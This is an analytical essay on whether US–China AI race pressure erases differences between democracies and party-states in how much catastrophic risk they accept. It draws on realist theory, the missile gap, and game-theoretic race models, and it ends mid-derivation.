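# Whether international race pressure overrides regime-type differences in AI risk appetite

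## What the question asks

States have repeatedly competed over technologies that could harm them as well as their rivals. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case, and advanced artificial intelligence is the current one. Some scholars expect such competition to push democracies and dictatorships to take the same risks, because neither can accept coming second. This view fits structural realism, the theory that the absence of a world government and the distribution of power explain state behaviour better than domestic politics does. Others expect political institutions, and the incentives they give leaders, to keep determining how much risk each state accepts.

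Two rival governments can each build a technology that might give the first to finish a lasting advantage. Rushing leaves less time to make it safe, and a bad enough failure would be catastrophic for both. Each might gladly slow down if the other did, but neither wants to slow down alone.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that the United States and China could end up in this position. They name three dangers: the rival wins anyway, the competition sets off a war, or people lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. The two countries lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months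 behind.

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang that officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a forecast, and nobody has observed a government making that choice about AI. The quoted passage doesn't name a country, and it wouldn't need to if race pressure overrides domestic politics. Otherwise, the risk officials would tolerate depends heavily on which country they govern.

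### Pressure, appetite and regime

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or accept more danger because a rival may gain an advantage first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) opens with the point that firms, laboratories and states may all benefit from being first, and that the incentive to move fast also creates pressure to accept more risk.

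Race pressure depends on what leaders believe, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders who fear a rival is about to gain the means for a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. By the same reasoning, a government can feel strong race pressure from a rival that is not racing. It can also feel that pressure in one field and not in another. The volume's essays share no single definition of a "race", and its editors cite an article that counts five between the United States and China.

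The phrase "race pressure" can also blur the difference between speed and danger. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long, murky period before AI reaches general human ability, when states are likely to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. If Kreps is right, a government that speeds up has not necessarily accepted more danger, so the fact that two governments are both hurrying would be weak evidence of how much risk they are willing to take.

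Risk appetite is how much chance of catastrophe a government will accept for a given gain. It differs from the risk actually taken, which also depends on opportunity, competence and beliefs about the danger. A reckless government without advanced chips takes no frontier AI risk, while a cautious one may take a lot if its engineers are careless. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that sees no chance of losing control can race ahead with an ordinary appetite for risk. Race pressure raises the gain from going faster or the loss from going slower, so a government will take more risk under it even if its appetite never changes.

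Regime type means how rulers gain, keep and lose power, and who can check them. In a democracy, voters choose the government in free and competitive elections. Legislatures and courts usually limit the government between elections, though how firmly varies. In a party-state, such as China or the Soviet Union, a single party's organisation directs the government. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, security forces and policy without effective institutional checks.

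The distinction between party-states and personalist rule matters as much as the distinction between democracy and autocracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, classified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 by whether a party, a royal family, the military as an institution, or a narrow group around one individual controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. Of the personalist dictators who fell from power, 69% faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders who fell in dominant-party regimes, the category closest to a party-state. Rulers with such different prospects could well differ in how much risk they accept. Researchers who grouped them all as autocracies might average a cautious group with a reckless one, find a result close to that for democracies, and wrongly conclude that regime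 type made no difference.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue about races often slide between these statements:

- Race pressure raises risk-taking in every kind of regime.
- Race pressure explains more of the variation in risk-taking than regime type does.
- Race pressure, once it is high enough, erases the difference between regimes.

Of the three claims, only the claim that the difference disappears describes override: under enough pressure, changing a state's regime type would barely affect the risk it takes. The other two claims can both be true while override is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we could measure the chance of catastrophe that a democracy and a party-state each accept, first under low pressure and then under high pressure.

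| Invented pattern | Democracy, low to high pressure | Party-state, low to high pressure | Gap between them | Share of variation due to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel rise | 2% to 12% | 6% to 16% | 4 points, then 4 | 86% |
| Widening gap | 2% to 8% | 6% to 24% | 4 points, then 16 | 51% |
| Override | 2% to 14% | 6% to 14% | 4 points, then 0 | 93% |

In every row, pressure raises risk-taking in both regimes and explains more of the variation than regime type does. But in the parallel rise, the difference between the regimes stays the same, and in the widening gap, pressure makes it four times as large. (In the widening gap, pressure explains 51% of the variation, regime type 36%, and their interaction 13%.) So a finding that "competition matters more than regime type" does not show that pressure overrides regime differences, however much of the variation pressure explains.

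That share also depends on which cases one compares. Among states under equally strong pressure, pressure explains none of the variation in risk appetite.

The answer also depends on whether the difference is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In the parallel rise, the party-state begins by accepting three times the democracy's risk and ends by accepting a third more. The ratio shrinks, but the gap stays at four percentage points. Percentage points seem the better measure for catastrophes, because a four-point gap means one extra disaster in every 25 such gambles at either level of pressure.

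In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) study why countries' regulations grow alike. They track the average strictness of a policy across countries separately from the spread around that average. If the average falls and the spread stays the same, the countries have moved in the same direction without becoming more similar. People who talk about a "race to the bottom" in AI safety often don't specify whether they mean that standards are falling or that countries are becoming more similar.

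### Why convergence is not enough

Convergence means rival states' policies becoming more alike over time, whatever the cause. Override is a claim about one particular cause, international race pressure. Holzinger and Knill list several causes of convergence that could explain American and Chinese AI rules becoming more alike. A powerful outsider can demand a policy, or a treaty can require it. Governments can adjust to economic competition, copy one another, or learn from one another's experience. They can also adopt the same policy independently because they face the same problem.

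Economic competition looks most like race pressure, but Holzinger and Knill have in mind businesses that threaten to move abroad, not a military rival. The independent route is a serious possibility for AI. Developers in both countries build on similar methods and will meet similar failures, so the two governments might settle on similar tests or exemptions without giving each other much thought. Common learning would also make policies converge without rivalry, for example if officials in both capitals read about the same accident and tighten the same rule.

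Company lobbying is harder to separate from race pressure, because lobbyists use the race as their argument. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers and industry leaders increasingly cite international competition to resist domestic regulation, especially in the United States but also in China. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the American lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

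If officials come to believe the warnings, they feel real race pressure, even if the threat is exaggerated. But companies would have reasons to want light rules even without foreign competitors. When a government relaxes a rule mainly to please an industry, and mentions China because it is a good argument, the rivalry is a justification for the change rather than its main cause. The public record will often fit both explanations.

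Differences between American and Chinese policy today would not disprove override either. Override is the claim that regimes behave alike under the *same* high pressure. A state in the lead and a state trying to catch up may feel quite different pressures, and if China is not racing while many in Washington believe it is, the two governments are not facing the same situation.

Governments' written policies are an imperfect guide to the risks they accept. Holzinger and Knill analyse only the programmes governments adopt, and caution that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. Two countries with near-identical AI rules could tolerate very different amounts of danger if only one enforces them.

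### Leaders change more often than regimes

A new government may reverse its predecessor's policy on a dangerous technology within weeks, but the regime usually stays the same, so the reversal is usually not evidence about regime type. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine whose interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can constrain the leader. After assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle, and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, one autocracy replaced another and the rules changed completely. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime.

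How much power one leader holds can vary within a party-state, as it has in China. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) recounts that after Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age to prevent any one person from gathering too much power. It argues that Xi Jinping is taking the country back to personalistic dictatorship. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright were more cautious in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, judging in 2018 that Xi was moving towards personalist rule but had not reached it. Xi largely controlled appointments to the party's top committee and the security apparatus, but he had no security force loyal to him alone and still worked within a strong party. China therefore belongs among the party-states, though the extent of its personalist traits is debatable.

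Democracies also vary in this respect, enough that Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, built an index of it covering 1991 to 2020. A country's classification can also change. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) moved the United States from "liberal democracy" to the weaker "electoral democracy" for 2025. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. Its election score held steady, but the institute reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them. China remained a "closed autocracy". A comparison of the two countries in 2026 is therefore between a democracy with weakened checks and a party-state with a dominant leader, which is a smaller contrast than the labels "democracy" and "autocracy" suggest.

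If race pressure were strong enough to override differences between institutions, we would expect it to override differences between leaders' personalities and party platforms too. A large change in safety policy after an ordinary election, with the foreign threat unchanged, would therefore be evidence against override. It would not be evidence that regime type matters, since the regime did not change.

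### Where evidence can come from

No government has yet raced to superintelligence and left records of its reasoning, so the evidence is indirect. Theories of international politics and domestic institutions offer reasons to expect either result, but both effects can operate at once, and theory alone does not show how strong each is relative to the other. Mathematical models make the reasoning exact, though their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions. Cross-national statistics cover many countries and decades, but countries are not assigned regimes or rivals at random, and most of the data concern wars and weapons rather than AI.

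Experimenters, unlike historians, can assign conditions at random. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development under fixed rules while the researchers varied the private cost of taking risks. But such participants don't answer to a party, an electorate or a security service. Surveys of citizens, and sometimes officials, record only what people say they would accept. Cold War archives document the risks governments took with plutonium, warheads and germs, but they cover few countries and much remains secret. The record on AI up to December 2026 covers the technology and rivals in question, but only two countries over a few years, during which the technology, the leaders and the perceived threat all changed together.

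## The arguments from international competition and from domestic institutions

The best-known argument that rivalry makes states alike comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding text of structural realism. It goes roughly like this:

1. No world government exists to protect states or enforce their agreements. Waltz calls this condition anarchy.
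2. Each state therefore has to look after its own security.
3. States that do this less well than others suffer, and may lose their independence.
4. Governments see who is succeeding and copy them, especially their weapons and military organisation.
5. Competitors come to resemble one another, whatever their ideologies.

Waltz attributes the resemblance to competition and socialisation. Competition produces "a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors", because a state that ignores a rival's successful innovation suffers for it. Socialisation is a gentler process in which states that constantly deal with one another pick up common habits. Waltz's example is Soviet Russia, whose first foreign minister, Leon Trotsky, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. But by 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending conferences and bargaining much as other countries'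 diplomats did.

The argument from international competition gives no role to elections, parties or constitutions. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argues that the spread of democracy would not change international politics, because even if every state were a democracy, no authority would stand above them and none could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy. He adds that becoming democracies did not change how France and Britain behaved towards each other. But these examples concern enmity and war, and two states can be equally hostile to each other while accepting very different risks with their own technology.

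### The fear of being exploited

Anarchy is always present, but the pressure it creates varies a lot. Robert Jervis (1978) explains why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma exists when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Jervis compares it to a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they eat well, but a hunter who doubts the others may run off after a rabbit, leaving those who stayed with nothing. Jervis argues that the main driver of the dilemma is what a state loses by cooperating when the other side does not, which in a technology race means slowing down alone.

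How dangerous it is for a state to wait depends on its circumstances. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Jervis expects the pressure to be worst where attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Even states that are content with what they have "will therefore behave like aggressors" under those conditions. This is about as close as Jervis comes to saying that international pressure overrides differences between regimes, and it applies only under those conditions. Where defence is easier, states can safely react slowly.

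How vulnerable leaders feel is partly a matter of judgement. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both groups lived in the same democracy and faced the same rival, so neither regime type nor the rival's behaviour can explain why they disagreed.

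Officials can also persuade themselves to enter a race. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concludes in favour of building without mentioning the possibility that neither country builds.

John Mearsheimer, another structural realist, thinks Waltz left out a necessary step. In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer points out that if states wanted only to survive and knew this about one another, they would have no reason to be afraid. Competition requires uncertainty about intentions. A government can't know what another government will want in ten years, and it has nobody to call for help if it guesses wrong. So states try to become as powerful as they can, and sometimes miss chances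 for peace.

Mearsheimer's interviewers objected that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had calmed Western fears by cutting forces suited to surprise attack. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet collapse was what mattered, but he conceded that his theory would suffer "a mortal blow" if someone proved that states can communicate their intentions.

This uncertainty explains why a rival's democratic constitution might not reassure anyone, but not why a state's own constitution would fail to restrain its engineers. An argument for the first claim can easily be mistaken for an argument for the second. Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised the theory as a major advance but complained that it gave "short shrift" to domestic politics.

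### Who can punish a leader

The domestic argument is that ordinary people suffer much of the harm if a dangerous programme goes wrong, and in a democracy they vote. A leader who expects them to find out therefore has a selfish reason to spend time and money on safety. Before anything goes wrong, a legislature can also withhold funds or make officials testify, and a court can halt a project that breaks the law.

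Voters can only punish failures they hear about. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that functioning democracies do not have famines, partly because newspapers report hunger early and governments that ignore the reports lose elections. Free reporting of accidents might prevent disasters in a similar way, by leading the public to demand repairs after each near miss. But governments can classify a weapons accident more easily than they can hide a famine, and race pressure gives them a respectable reason to do so.

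Some autocrats are accountable too. Jessica Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that where a party or military elite can remove a ruler, its members punish failure in war much as voters might. A personalist ruler has less to fear from colleagues and is less likely to hear bad news from them. Weeks writes about war, not AI safety. A party elite that would remove a leader over a lost war might also do so over a technological disaster, but only if its members blamed the leader for it.

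Personalist dictators can have less reason to be careful than party leaders, even though Geddes and colleagues find that they fare worst when they fall. A leader is deterred by the chance of falling multiplied by the chance of a bad end afterwards. Geddes and colleagues report rates of exile, prison or death after losing office of 37% for party leaders and 69% for personalist rulers. Suppose, using invented chances of removal, that a failed gamble gives a party leader a 50% chance of losing office and a personalist ruler a 10% chance. The party leader then faces about a 19% chance of exile, prison or death, and the personalist ruler about 7%.

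### When accountability makes things worse

Voters who fear a rival may reward the candidate who promises to go faster. Waltz notes that democratic leaders sometimes give in to their citizens' fervour for war, or try to arouse it.

Voters can also hold back a government that ought to hurry. Waltz recalls Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin's remark that calling for British rearmament against Germany in 1935 would have lost his party the next election. Waltz treats this as a fault of democracy, because the government responded to politics at home when it should have responded to the threat abroad. The example is also awkward for the override argument, because if Baldwin was right, the German threat had not yet overridden electoral politics in 1935. A realist can answer that Britain did eventually rearm, but in a race a delay of a few years could decide the result.

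Elected leaders also leave office on a schedule. A president with two years left gets the credit for a technological lead now, while a successor may have to deal with any resulting accident. A ruling party that expects to govern for decades has more reason to care about what happens later. It may also be unusually afraid of losing control of a technology, because it stays in power by preventing any independent centre of power from forming. But the party may want the technology badly if it helps to watch and manage the population. Institutions could therefore matter a great deal even if democracies are not more careful.

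Race pressure may also change domestic institutions. Waltz observes that liberal democracies look less liberal as they prepare for a war they fear. If legislators stop asking questions and judges defer to claims of secrecy, a democracy could come to accept the same risks as an autocracy while still holding elections. Rivalry would then override regime type more slowly, by weakening the checks that made the regimes differ.

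### Pressure that passes through institutions

Neoclassical realists build domestic politics into realist theory. They hold that relative power sets the broad direction of a country's foreign policy, while its institutions and its leaders' perceptions shape how it responds. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, in their *Introduction* to a 2009 volume on the subject, describe an imperfect "transmission belt" between international pressure and the policies states choose. They argue that outcomes generally reflect the distribution of power in the long run, but that one can rarely predict a state's short-run policy from its international position alone. A race over frontier AI might last only a few years, so the short-run claim may be the relevant one.

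Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, applies this to imitation. Outside threats give a state a reason to copy the leading powers or to out-innovate them. Its response depends on "state power", the government's ability to draw money and people from society, which rests on institutions, nationalism and ideology. Taliaferro uses the experience of six great powers over three centuries to illustrate that this is plausible rather than to test it. The starkest contrast is between nineteenth-century China and Japan, which faced the same Western threat. As Taliaferro (2012) recounts in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, the Qing dynasty could not mobilise enough resources to defend itself, while Japan's new rulers spent twenty years methodically copying the European powers. Neither country was a democracy, so the contrast suggests that domestic structure mattered but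 not that democracy did.

A government's power to act is different from its willingness to accept risk. A strong state can build AI faster, but it can also inspect it more thoroughly. Even the link between a strong state and a strong military needs explaining. According to *State capacity, military modernisation and balancing* (2025), neoclassical realists often assume this link without specifying how it works, and some measure state capacity by military spending, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

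Another, more general problem with neoclassical realism is that, with enough domestic factors to choose from, a scholar can explain almost any policy after the fact. To test the theory, scholars would have to predict which institution will change a state's response, and in which direction.

### The missile gap

A scare in the United States between 1957 and 1961 shows how hard it can be to separate foreign pressure from domestic politics. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 projected that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. In fact, the United States was ahead. The estimate of September 1961, which drew on satellite photographs, put the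 Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

Part of the pressure was external. The Soviet Union did have a missile, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In a closed party-state, no opposition politician or newspaper could contradict him. The uncertainty Mearsheimer describes therefore contributed to the pressure, but the Soviet regime helped create that uncertainty.

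Americans also inflated the supposed missile gap. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, estimated a larger Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack President Dwight Eisenhower's Republican administration. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he would not reveal them. Because the best evidence was secret, free debate spread the alarming claims instead of correcting them.

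Eisenhower expanded missile programmes but resisted demands to do much more. Kennedy won the 1960 election, and in February 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap. Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles the following month, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If fear of the gap had been the main cause of the buildup, the programme should have slowed once that fear disappeared.

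Whether this counts against realism depends on the version of realism. Waltz thought American Cold War policy was too militarised and aggressive. Mearsheimer says his theory predicts most of it, because a great power seeks superiority rather than parity. On his account, Kennedy had reason to build more missiles even without a missile gap. But this does not easily explain why Kennedy and Eisenhower differed, since they faced the same rival and led the same kind of regime.

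The scare looks like a real external threat that domestic politics enlarged several times over. Race pressure is hard to compare with regime type because the two regimes produced part of that pressure themselves, one through secrecy and the other through electoral competition. The scare tells us less about safety, since the number of missiles a country builds doesn't determine how carefully it builds them.

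### From broad tendencies to safety margins

Waltz's theory may have no implications for safety margins. Waltz said repeatedly that it explains broad patterns of international outcomes and is not a theory of foreign policy. It predicts that states in similar positions will behave similarly, though not identically. Mearsheimer calls the exclusion of foreign policy an "escape hatch" because it lets Waltz leave any foolish state behavior to some other theory. The exclusion also means that, without added premises, Waltz's theory cannot show that race pressure overrides regime-type differences.

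One such premise is that safety slows a state down. Testing takes time, but some safety measures also make a system work better. A missile that explodes in its silo does not work as a deterrent, and an AI system that ignores its operators is of little use to them. If careful states built better weapons, other states would imitate them and become more careful too.

The argument from international competition also assumes that governments can see which safety practices lead to success. But a rival's missiles are much easier to count than the devices that prevent an accidental launch. Results are also a poor guide to safety when disasters are rare. A state that runs a 5% risk of catastrophe every year has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). If it did, it would look like a success to its rivals, who might copy its speed without learning how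 lucky it had been.

Selection among states is also weak. Waltz borrowed the idea of competition from economics, where badly run firms go bankrupt, but he noted that states rarely die. With only two leading competitors, there are too few failures to eliminate a bad level of caution, and nobody would learn from a catastrophe that destroyed both.

So the case for override has to rest on leaders' deliberate calculations, which is closer to Mearsheimer's theory than to Waltz's. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers act rationally and want to survive. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) again treats great-power competition as endemic, and India's World, in a summary, quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". But states can choose how to compete. Before the Iraq War, Mearsheimer preferred living with Iraqi nuclear weapons to fighting a preventive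 war, because he thought the war would be a disaster. A state that wants to survive has reason not to gamble with a technology that could destroy it, and also reason not to let a rival get it first. Which reason prevails depends on how likely leaders think each disaster is.

If states were unitary and rational in this way, regime type should make little difference even when pressure is low. The domestic argument is that they are not, because the choices that keep a leader in power can differ from those that keep the state secure. A leader who will lose power unless the programme succeeds might accept a risk that would be foolish for the country. Rivalry makes this problem worse if the leader would lose office for falling behind, but has little effect on it if nobody at home can remove the leader either way.

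### What each side should expect to see

The two views lead to different expectations, provided that the states compared face similar threats and have similar technology.

| What happens | If pressure overrides regime type | If institutions still decide |
|---|---|---|
| The threat to a democracy and a party-state grows | Both accept more risk and the gap between them nearly closes | Both may accept more risk, but a substantial gap remains |
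| A leader escapes the control of colleagues, courts or legislators while the threat stays high | Little change in accepted risk | Accepted risk changes, probably upwards |
| Officials learn that the rival is weaker than they feared | Both regimes slow down or add safeguards | The response depends on who at home gains from continuing |
| An accident reveals a new danger | Both regimes make only the repairs that cost little time | Repairs depend on who hears of the accident and can punish those responsible |

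Neoclassical realists would expect pressure to move both regimes, but by different amounts, as in the right-hand column. Evidence from a single point in time can't settle the question. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the AI race between the superpowers as constrained only by money and physical limits. Even if he is correct, rivalry could have made both governments abandon caution, or neither may ever have wanted to restrain its companies.

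A leader's escape from control is an especially useful case because an institution changes while the country and its rival stay the same. Xi Jinping's concentration of power and the weakening of American legislative checks in 2025 are roughly this kind of change, although other conditions also changed in both cases.

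## Mathematical models of technology races

Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety a competitor would give up for a better chance of finishing first. They specify what each competitor can choose and how it values every outcome. Then they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. Of the four models most relevant to whether race pressure overrides regime differences, only one can represent regime type.

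### Safety as a handicap

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

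A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

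$$\text{safety} = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

All the teams have the same enmity and lose the same amount from a disaster. They differ only in capability, so the model does not include regime type.

### When a laggard gambles

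In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, instead models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state moves through three levels of knowledge at random intervals. In every period, it either waits or deploys a version of the technology, up to the most powerful one its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster, except at the top level of knowledge, where no version can cause one. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Because e is below 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

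Suppose one state is a level behind. If it deploys immediately, it has to use technology at the limit of its understanding. If it catches up first, it can get the same performance more safely, but the leader may win in the meantime. The laggard waits unless enmity is high and its crude version has a decent chance of working. In that case it deploys immediately, and the race is more dangerous than if the two states were equally advanced. The leader may rush too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

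Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and their numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely. They consider only the safest equilibrium in each case, so a real race could be more dangerous.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In the example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and they use a weaker, safer version if they draw level. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

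This model also has no variable for regime type. The two states share one level of enmity and follow the same strategy, so either would gamble if it were behind. A party-state that takes more risk than a democratic rival may therefore be doing so only because it is behind.

### Luck and knowledge of the rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again have a performance k equal to capability minus safety, but state 1 now wins with probability

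$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a competitor's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that effort would produce a bomb, and they spent accordingly.

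Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
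| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader needs a comfortable margin to be careful without risking its lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck weakens this "curse" of public information. If the race is not very decisive, even two states that know they are evenly matched have little to gain from cutting corners. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

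Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offer historical cases as illustrations, and their theory is flexible enough to fit quite different ones. They attribute the buildup during the missile gap scare to secrecy, and the rush to launch a satellite after Sputnik to public knowledge that the race was close. Americans sped up both times, so these two cases can't show whether secrecy or public knowledge is safer. In a plain-language summary, the researchers warn against relying heavily on any one model. They had noticed that leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict.

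### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show why competitors might keep racing even when the danger outweighs the prize. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. With more firms, the industry devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

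Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms join the race in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". As an invented example, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 if it won and no catastrophe occurred. If the firm stays out, its rivals create a 40% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45% and the firm has an even chance of being the winner. Its expected result is 0.5 × 0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 100, or about −31. Joining is better than staying out, although the firm would prefer that nobody raced.

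Governments could reason the same way, and one that did might look reckless without having an unusual appetite for risk. The result may not carry over to a contest between two states, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive it for markets above a certain size.

### Where regime type could enter

Political institutions could affect a race by changing how hostile a leader is to the rival, how much the leader values winning, how much of the loss the leader would bear, and how much the state can hide. These four factors appear in the three models of teams or states as follows.

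| | Armstrong and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to the rival | Included, the same for all teams | Included, the same for both states | Included, the same for both states |
| Value of winning | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Share of the loss | Same for all teams | Same for both states | Cost of a disaster differs between states in one extension |
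| Secrecy | Three cases, imposed from outside | None: each sees the other's knowledge | Three cases, imposed from outside |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a prize for the winning firm and a catastrophe that hits every firm, but they do not model regimes. All four models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, so a leader's interests cannot differ from those of the country or firm.

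This limits what the models can contribute to the argument over override, because they assume away the difference that pressure is supposed to erase.

The exception is Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension on regime type. They suppose that democracies consider a disaster more harmful than autocracies do, by analogy with research on democracies' greater care to limit casualties in war. They prove that a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average harm from a disaster rises. They add that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. Judging from the payoffs, this seems to be because a careless rival is more likely to win and its victory is more likely to end in disaster. That makes the rival's victory worth less to everyone, so the careful state gains more by winning.

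The extension assumes that democracies are more careful. The proof is about average safety, so it doesn't establish whether the gap between the two regimes grows or shrinks as pressure rises.

### A worked example

In an illustrative race with invented numbers, the leaders of two states each choose a level of risk x, from 0 for the most careful programme possible to 1 for the most reckless. State 1 wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3(x₁ − x₂). The probability of a disaster is 0.1(x₁² + x₂²), whoever wins. As a state takes more risk, its chance of winning therefore rises at a constant rate, while the chance of disaster rises at an increasing rate.

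State 1's leader values winning at V, which stands for race pressure, and bears a share s of a loss of 100. The leader wants to maximise

$$V\,[0.5 + 0.3(x_1 - x_2)] - 100s \times 0.1(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

Raising x₁ slightly brings a gain of 0.3V per unit and a loss of 20sx₁ per unit. These are equal at

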